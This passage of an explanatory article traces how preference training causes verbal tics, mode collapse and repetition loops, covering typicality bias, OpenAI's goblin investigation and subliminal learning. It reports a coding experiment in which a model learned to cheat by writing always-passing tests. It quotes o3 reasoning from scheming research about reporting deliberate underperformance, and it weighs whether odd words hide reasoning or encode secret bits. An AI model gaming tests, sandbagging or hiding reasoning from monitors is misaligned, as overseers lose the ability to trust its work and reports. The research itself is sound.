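π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(x, y) / β)

If α is positive, optimisation raises the old distribution to a power greater than 1. Among equally useful responses, only this power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the model used two equally good phrases 60% and 40% of the time, and α is four times beta, which makes the power 5. The more common phrase then gets 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 88%, and the other gets 12%. Optimisation changes the model itself, but the effect is the same as sampling between the two original phrase probabilities at a temperature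 of 0.2.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. This means that a response one standard deviation more typical than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

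They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and compared the responses' probabilities under five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs weren't matched on correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets. Even the HelpSteer pairs were matched only on correctness, so the more typical responses may have been clearer or better organised.

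The estimates of α must be rescaled before they go into the formula, however, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the researchers measured the average per token. In a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With a beta of 0.05, the power is only 1.06, and a 60/40 choice between phrases becomes 61/39. In a ten-token response, the power is 2.1 and the choice becomes 70/30. A bias of the measured size could therefore make very short outputs noticeably more uniform, but would hardly affect any one phrase in a long answer.

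Typicality bias also doesn't explain some of the words that models overuse very well. The Llama base model almost never used "nuanced", so a preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability would tend to make the word even rarer. Its rise must have another cause, such as a reward for the word itself or imitation of another model's responses.

The theory fits better when a model keeps giving the same answer to an open-ended request. In one of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' examples, five separate requests for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a car running over a fork in the road. In another, three stories generated from the same opening words all began with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, whose side of the bed was cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as a characteristic name for Google's Gemma models and Elias as one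 for some other models.

### Where the variety goes

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and preference training accounts for only part of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much poems from a 70-billion-parameter model differed in meaning at successive stages of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO. Typicality bias in preference data can't explain the first, larger drop, because it happened before the model was trained on any preferences.

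*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with published training data. It measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning, using prompts from 15 tasks. The changes below are in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set at 100%.

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
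|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from examples written by just two other models, and lost most of its variety during that supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct version had examples from more sources and lost less at the same stage, which left more for direct preference optimisation to remove. The data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method, although the comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think version.

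Studies of other models disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

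Losing variety is also different from acquiring a tic. On creative writing, the Think version's stories became more similar in meaning (its variety score fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (0.23 to 0.80). An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers. This accounted for 62% of the drop on MBPP, a programming test, compared with about 17% on a test of following instructions.

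When a model settles on one option, raising the temperature may not make its choices much more varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to choose evenly among several options, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some questions, the top option led by more than 14 in log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

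### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The RLHF solution multiplies the odds of a response according to its score, so if a reward model overrates a certain kind of response by *e*, training multiplies the odds of that response by an extra exp(*e* / β). This may not matter much early on, when there are plenty of real improvements to make. Later, a growing share of the gains in score can come from the reward model's mistakes. The result is over-optimisation, in which responses improve for a while and then get worse, even as the score continues to rise.

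Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model can score well on new prompts too, because the fault is in the measure. His examples include models that repeat rare tokens because of a numerical oddity in the reward model. Stock phrases may be a more ordinary example. Once an answer is correct, it is hard to earn more reward for correctness, but a model can easily add a cheerful opening to any answer, so small bonuses for style could account for much of the reward still available late in training.

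One way to detect over-optimisation is to split a preference dataset in half, train a reward model on each half, and use only one of them to train the chat model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment of this kind by Bai and colleagues, in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. But this method probably misses many stylistic quirks. If the raters liked exclamation marks, both halves of the data would reflect that, and both reward models would reward them.

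A higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation for a given distance from the reference model, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is the output of a trained model.

### DPO and checkable answers

DPO aims at the same optimum. Its implicit reward comes from rearranging the solution above, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

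P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

DPO can also exaggerate a preference. If raters chose A over B 52.4% of the time, the best fit changes the log-odds of A against B by 0.096 / β, exactly as in RLHF. But most pairs have only one label, and for a single pair the fit keeps improving as the model favours the chosen response more strongly. In practice, the length of training and disagreement among the other pairs limit how far this goes.

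DPO's pressure on style differs in some ways from that of RLHF. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no rollouts, so it doesn't keep producing new responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes. If both responses in a pair open with the same "Certainly!", the opening cancels out of the formula, and training on that pair doesn't directly favour or discourage it. If only the preferred response has it, the opening gets credit along with the rest of the response, much as in RLHF. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open how over-optimisation would appear in this setting. Lambert, citing later work, says that such methods are still prone to it.

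Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A gushing right answer and a plain right answer then get the same reward, and their relative odds are unchanged at the optimum. Training affects style only indirectly, for instance if responses with a certain phrase are more often right.

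Actual training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training usually can't produce the ideal model, which keeps all its old variety among right answers. It much more easily produces a model that gives the same right answer almost every time, and that model earns nearly the full reward. When beta is small, that reward outweighs the penalty for lost variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting that loss.

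The Olmo 3 results partly fit this. The final training stage for both Think and Instruct was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with no KL penalty. It made the wording of responses more uniform on nearly all tasks, though the reward did not favour any style in general. Yet RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, kept 93% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the effect of RLVR depends on the state of the model when it begins.

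A large beta isn't always an acceptable remedy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* compared a small Qwen2.5 model trained with a beta of 0.3 with one that rehearsed a range of correct solutions it had already found. On a task called PantryPlan, the large beta gave more variety (0.93 against 0.56) and slightly more success within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On a mathematical task, it also gave more variety, but the success rate within eight attempts was only 21%, against 82% with rehearsal.

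## How a rewarded habit spreads to other settings and later models

In practice, a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, even though the formula for the RLHF optimum applies to each prompt separately. If a reward favours a word only under one system prompt, an ideally trained model would use the word more under that prompt and exactly as often as before under every other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed public example of this spread. It traces the frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced only a small share of ChatGPT's responses.

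### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking its output for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and a rare word could still be rare after such an increase.

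The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". When OpenAI looked again, it found that the creature words clustered in responses to people who had chosen the Nerdy personality. The system prompt for Nerdy described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

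A prompt that asks for playfulness could produce some goblins even if training hadn't encouraged them. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The task had to be the same because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins anyway. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

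OpenAI doesn't report how large this bonus was, although its size relative to beta would largely determine its effect. It also doesn't explain where the scores came from, so the case doesn't show that people liked the goblins. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could equally have come from a reward model or an AI judge.

Because the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, the audit could explain the goblins there but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if the rate under the Nerdy prompt tripled from 2% of responses to 6%, the rate elsewhere might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09%. Few users would notice the second increase, but it would apply to a much larger number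 of responses, since ChatGPT's other responses outnumbered the Nerdy ones by 39 to 1.

Equal relative growth also leaves the ratio between the two rates unchanged. If the rates grew in proportion throughout training, the reward can't explain why goblins were so much more common under the Nerdy prompt than elsewhere. The wording of the prompt probably caused much of that difference, and the reward then raised both rates.

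### Why the habit didn't stay under one prompt

A model uses the same parameters whatever its system prompt, so training under one prompt can change its behaviour under others. In a toy model, the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are *a* in ordinary conversations and *a* + *b* under the Nerdy prompt. Rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt increases both *a* and *b*. If each rises by 0.7, the odds of a goblin quadruple under the Nerdy prompt and double everywhere else. For the odds to rise by nearly the same proportion in both settings, as they did at OpenAI, almost all of the change has to be in *a*. A real model has no single parameter for goblins, but many of the parameters that make a goblin likely will be in use under every prompt.

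Little in training would oppose the change in ordinary conversations. If the rewards there don't depend on whether a response mentions goblins, only the KL penalty counters the change, and it hardly increases when a rare word becomes a few times more common. If the only change is that the share of responses with a goblin rises from 0.03% to 0.09%, the KL divergence is about 0.0004, and the penalty is beta times that.

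How far a habit spreads depends on the system prompt under which the model learns it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this with a version of the goblin case on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 ordinary user requests under the first line of the Nerdy prompt, with an added instruction to always mention a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on these answers, without the added instruction and with a different system prompt for each copy. Finally, they counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others.

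When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The Qwen copy mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under the training prompt and an average of 39.4% under the others. For the Llama copy, the rates were 60.1% and 50.5%. The habit spread much less after training under the Nerdy prompt, where the gap between that prompt and the rest was 61.9 percentage points. In a related test, the rates averaged over three training prompts were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere.

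The small models mostly kept the habit to the Nerdy line they learned it under, which seems to count against OpenAI's account. But the habit did spread across prompts when the model already had it. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it further under three prompts. Under other prompts, the share of responses with goblins rose from 46.4% before the further training to 68.0% after it, close to the 72.8% under the three training prompts. So once a model mentions goblins in its ordinary responses, training it to do so in one persona can make them more common in others too.

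Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona influences all the others. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default too, and that change carries over to the other personas. They tested this on goblins and three other behaviours by measuring, before any fine-tuning, how far the model's internal activations under each training prompt were from those under no system prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

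Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the input the habit depended on. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at certain tokens with those of the original model and checked whether the mentions of goblins disappeared. In copies with a narrow habit, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed many of these mentions. In the "helpful assistant" copy, the habit depended on the short marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation.

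Two further experiments give mixed support to the explanation. In the first, the researchers added a KL penalty for changing the model's responses when it had no system prompt. This cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high at 61.0%. Since the penalty applied only without a system prompt, the drop under other prompts is good evidence that the habit had spread through the model's default behaviour. In the second, they trained the model to respond under the Nerdy line as it would by default, then taught it the goblin habit there. The gap narrowed only from 61.9 points to 51.3, although the habit should have spread freely if distance from the default were all that mattered.

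These models learned the goblin habit from examples, whereas OpenAI's learned it through reinforcement learning. The paper's closest evidence on reinforcement learning concerns cheating. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a prompt that called the model an expert Python programmer. The model could get full marks by writing a test that always passed. Cheating rose from zero to 49.8% of responses under the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. A behaviour rewarded under one prompt can evidently spread beyond that prompt, though a request to act as a programmer is probably closer to a model's default than the Nerdy personality is.

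### From one model to the next

Shared parameters explain how a habit spreads within a model. To explain how it reaches later models, OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that earn high rewards also contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some of the rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
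5. The model trained on those examples uses the word even more readily.

SFT on reused rollouts makes a word more common only if those rollouts contain it more often than the model's ordinary responses do. A model that imitates a random sample of its own responses should, on average, use the word about as often as before. But the reused rollouts could easily contain it more often if developers choose ones with high scores, or take many of them from a setting such as Nerdy. If 1% of ordinary responses mention a goblin but 4% of the chosen examples do, SFT pushes the next model towards 4%.

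SFT can also separate a habit from the prompt that produced it. If developers store a Nerdy response without its system prompt, the next model learns to answer ordinary requests in that style. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, that kind of training spread goblins most widely. Milička and colleagues suspected that the phrase "a testament to the" had spread between companies' models through borrowed examples, and the goblins may have spread the same way within one company.

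OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI's first remedy was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company also removed the reward that had favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded.

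Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. People running the model in OpenClaw, a tool for autonomous agents, also reported that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*. OpenAI's last remedy was an instruction in the Codex prompt not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt OpenAI posted on GitHub. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without it.

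### What the goblin case doesn't settle

OpenAI investigated its own models and didn't publish the rollouts, reward scores or training data behind its figures, so nobody outside the company can repeat the audit. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy to other conversations is only correlational. Mentions of goblins rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt during the same training, but another reward that favoured whimsical language everywhere could have had the same effect. The audit makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause. A stronger test, which OpenAI doesn't report running, would be to train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count the mentions of goblins in their ordinary responses.

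The drop after OpenAI retired the personality doesn't show that training caused the mentions either. If Nerdy responses supplied two-thirds of the mentions, removing the prompt would cut mentions by about two-thirds even if training had nothing to do with them. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because it kept the habit even though it was never offered with the personality. This fits the feedback loop, as do the goblins in its SFT data. But "many" examples isn't a rate, and any large collection of text will include some goblins. To show that the examples caused the habit, OpenAI would have to train the model again without them.

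OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if the goblins disappear from later models, it may be hard to tell which change was responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but as of early October 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published goblin counts for any GPT-6 model. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception and obeying restrictions but none on verbal tics.

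### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering out creature words may not be a complete remedy, because experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a habit can pass to another model without them. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on these answers without showing it the system prompt. They then asked the student 50 questions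 such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the system prompt that the student had seen in training. The same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers with no system prompt, and in 19.9% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. So this trait appeared mostly under the training prompt, much like the goblins that Zhao and colleagues taught under the Nerdy line.

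The result also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was weak with too few or too many added parameters, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. They conclude that the effect is an unstable by-product of LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect when they trained a whole model, so it doesn't always require LoRA. Their model was much smaller, with 160 million parameters.

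A list of numbers can carry a teacher model's liking for wolves because the bias slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student built on the same parameters can reproduce those choices by acquiring the same bias. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with a more direct intervention, which biased a teacher by adding a single vector to its activations while it wrote the training data. The student answered "cat" about 20 times as often as an unmodified model, and removing the vector from the training data prevented the effect.

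If this explanation is right, the student has to be similar enough to the teacher internally for the same bias to produce the same numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same parameters. They did not find the effect between models that began with different parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that the effect requires a shared starting point.

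Tang and colleagues tested the requirement by varying what teacher and student had in common. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. For small Pythia models, the table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain in those cases.

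| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was more common than chance in every row, so a shared base model isn't strictly required, though it makes the effect far larger. Even the figures for different Pythia models may be higher than they would be in practice, because the strongest transfer between them often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

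Besides numbers, a preference can spread through the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Developers often train a smaller student model on these probabilities, rather than only on the text the teacher writes. Tang and colleagues tried this with text that the students had written themselves, after screening it for the preferred animal's name and related words. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In separate tests that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect, but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model. Removing words from the training text wouldn't block this route, since the student can still learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to those words.

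Subliminal learning isn't needed to explain GPT-5.5's habit, because its training data contained explicit goblins. It matters more after those are filtered out. If OpenAI's next model learned from responses by a goblin-prone model with a closely related base, it could in principle pick up some of the habit even if none of those responses mentioned a goblin. The animal experiments don't show how likely this is. They measured a stated favourite animal, not a habit of putting creatures into metaphors, and the preference often faded under a different system prompt. A developer could test for this by training one model on the filtered responses and another on similar responses from a model without the habit, then counting goblins in both models' output.

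## Repeated words, loops and runs of exclamation marks

The goblins appeared in sentences that otherwise made sense, scattered across a very large number of conversations. A repetition loop happens within a single response, which usually begins normally and then gets stuck repeating a word, a sentence or an action. Training affects how easily a model falls into a loop. Once a loop has started, the repeated text tends to keep it going, because the model predicts each token from the text already in its context. Some endless rows of exclamation marks come instead from a fault in the software that runs the model.

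### Why a repetition continues

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to neural text degeneration, their term for the generic, repetitive text that models such as GPT-2 wrote when the software strongly favoured the most probable continuation. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in much newer models.

Human writers rarely repeat whole sentences. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports a rate of 0.01% in its test set of human-written Wikipedia text. But people do reuse words, and an article that has mentioned "glomerulus" once will probably mention it again. Copying from the context is therefore often a good way to predict text, which is probably why models learn to do it, but it becomes a problem when they copy their own output.

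*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's context raised the probability that the model would put "A" after the next "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. In every model tested, ten repetitions made a sentence significantly more probable. Researchers call this effect self-reinforcement.

Self-reinforcement makes a loop much harder to escape than a phrase that is merely common. Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence and has a 10% chance of moving on. If that chance never changes, the model will repeat the sentence nine more times on average before moving on. Now suppose each repetition halves the chance, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The model then has about an 81% chance of never moving on, in which case it will repeat the sentence until it reaches its length limit.

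*Learning to Break the Loop* divided sentences into five groups by their initial probability and found that self-reinforcement was usually stronger for the more probable ones. This helps explain why loops are common at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which tends to produce probable sentences. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured self-reinforcement in text that a model had generated itself, rather than in sentences planted by researchers, and found that it was strong under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling.

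A verbal tic could develop into a loop, since a model's favourite words start with a high probability. Something similar happens in full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that their loops consist mostly of short, common words such as "of", "you", "yeah" and "okay". In one such model, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was becoming more frequent before the loop began.

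That rise could have been an early symptom of some other problem, so the researchers also intervened by inserting the word "purple", which hadn't come up before, and counting how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In both models they tested, the more times they inserted the word, the more often the model said it.

### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models produce long traces, which gives them many opportunities to loop. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. These sequences can overlap, so a single word repeated 49 times in a row would just meet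 the definition. The measure separates loops from tics fairly well, because a stock phrase scattered through a response would not count.

All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, and the smaller ones looped more. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that wrote the traces it learned from, looped in 4%.

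Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in what it learned, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Most models also looped more on problems that were hard for them. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. This fits their explanation, but hard problems may also lead to longer traces, which give a loop more chances to start. The comparison used only 20 problems of each kind, and repeated responses to the same problem at temperature 0 add little evidence because they should be nearly identical.

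Their first proposed mechanism involves a choice between a step that makes progress, which is hard to learn, and an easy step that leads back to where the model was, such as restating a fact. Suppose there are *n* kinds of situation, all equally common, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step with probability *p*. A student that can't tell the situations apart does best by matching the teacher's average behaviour, which gives

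P(easy step) = *p*, and P(each progress-making step) = (1 − *p*) / *n*

The easy step becomes the student's most likely choice once *n* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. If the teacher takes the easy step 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3), this happens when the student confuses three situations (*n* = 3). The student then always takes the easy step at temperature 0, even though the teacher would always take the correct one at that temperature.

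Pipis and colleagues tested this with a small model that had to find its way through a star-shaped graph, where several paths lead away from a central point and only one reaches the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown that models learn to follow a path in such a graph but can only guess which one to take. In the new training data, the correct path appeared with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3. With five paths, a model that can only guess gives each path a probability of 0.14, less than half the 0.3 it gives to going back.

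By the temperature formula, such a model would go back every time at temperature 0, 90% of the time at 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. The trained models behaved broadly like this, looping often at low temperatures and far less at higher ones. Randomness helped them leave the centre, but on the harder graph their accuracy in choosing a path stayed near chance even at higher temperatures.

A trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B shows the same kind of failure on an AIME problem about arranging letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept deriving the same fact about how each word was formed, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the final loop, it made substantial progress from there, even at temperature 0, so the context didn't force every model to loop.

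The second mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard to learn. If a teacher divides its choices equally between two good methods, its student may end up favouring one by 51% to 49%. This hardly matters at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the student always chooses the favoured method, and chooses it again if it leads back to a similar decision. In another trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

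Self-reinforcement can then strengthen a loop that either mechanism has started. Many developers recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models to avoid loops, but Pipis and colleagues consider this a stopgap. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stopped looping but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. The graph experiments isolate the two mechanisms well, but they used small models on an artificial task, so they don't show how much each mechanism contributes to loops in practice.

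### What training adds

Repetitive training data is one source of repetitive output. Pipis and colleagues cite 2023 research that found the two were correlated, and say looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved their instruction data. Several of the ordinary instruct models they tested hardly looped.

Training for reasoning may have brought the problem back. The traces that models learn to imitate contain a lot of checking and backtracking, often introduced by "wait". This is useful when the check finds an error, so "wait" isn't always a tic. But a model may learn from these traces that going back, the easy step in the first mechanism, is nearly always acceptable, without learning what to do afterwards.

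Reinforcement learning discourages some repetition even without an explicit penalty. When the reward depends on a correct answer, a response that loops until it reaches its length limit receives no reward because it never gives an answer. But a response that repeats a word ten times, recovers and answers correctly receives the full reward. Since the usual algorithms spread the credit over the whole response, training makes the repetition more likely along with the good reasoning.

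Researchers at Meta observed something like this when training CWM, an open model for programming. A commenter quoted their account in a discussion of *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025). Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became less common early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later, after some responses containing gibberish had succeeded. A developer can add a penalty, but this may reduce performance. Another commenter quoted DeepSeek's report on R1, which had tended to mix languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the intended language, the model's performance fell slightly.

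### Whether the odd words help

OpenAI's o3 sometimes repeated words in its reasoning without getting permanently stuck. 1a3orn quotes examples from research on scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI. One trace contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another, o3 was deciding whether to report that it had deliberately underperformed. It repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Let's step back", then reached a decision.

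Researchers disagree about whether such words contribute to the reasoning or are a by-product of training. 1a3orn gives six possible explanations, which can overlap, and suggests evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| The words have acquired new meanings that make reasoning more efficient | Removing them greatly reduces accuracy, and their frequencies follow the same statistical law as words in human languages |
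| Training rewarded them by accident because they appeared near good reasoning | Removing them has little or no effect |
| Filler pushes old text further back in the context and helps the model try something new | They come in large blocks, removing them does some harm, and models with tools use fewer of them |
| The model is hiding its reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
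| The language drifts at random during training | Penalising unusual language costs nothing |
| Two learned routines interfere with each other | They appear mostly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two difficult subjects |

The evidence for deliberate hiding is weak. 1a3orn reports that when o3 solved scientific puzzles, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as the word appears in ordinary human text. When the puzzles concerned alignment, the figure was 6,943. If the word were meant to hide reasoning from people, it should have been more common in the alignment puzzles, where o3 had more reason to expect scrutiny. 1a3orn also sees no obvious way for such a habit to develop unless developers adjust the model according to what its traces contain.

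R1's language reward lowered the model's performance, which is some evidence against random drift as an explanation, since replacing words that had merely drifted should not have affected performance. But that reward targeted the mixing of languages, which may have a different cause from repeated words. Adding any second goal to training can also make a model slightly worse at the first.

One commenter argued that a model could hide information in ordinary word choice. For example, choosing among eight near-synonyms for "firm" in "a firm plan" could encode 3 bits. 1a3orn replied that "robust" and "reasonable" already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to invent a private code for them. 1a3orn added that models have difficulty reasoning in hidden codes even when researchers try to teach them.

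METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its tests that GPT-5's reasoning sometimes contained long rows of dots. A commenter pointed out that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the model probably wasn't using the visible dots to keep count of anything. The uniform length could reflect how the model's vocabulary groups dots into tokens.

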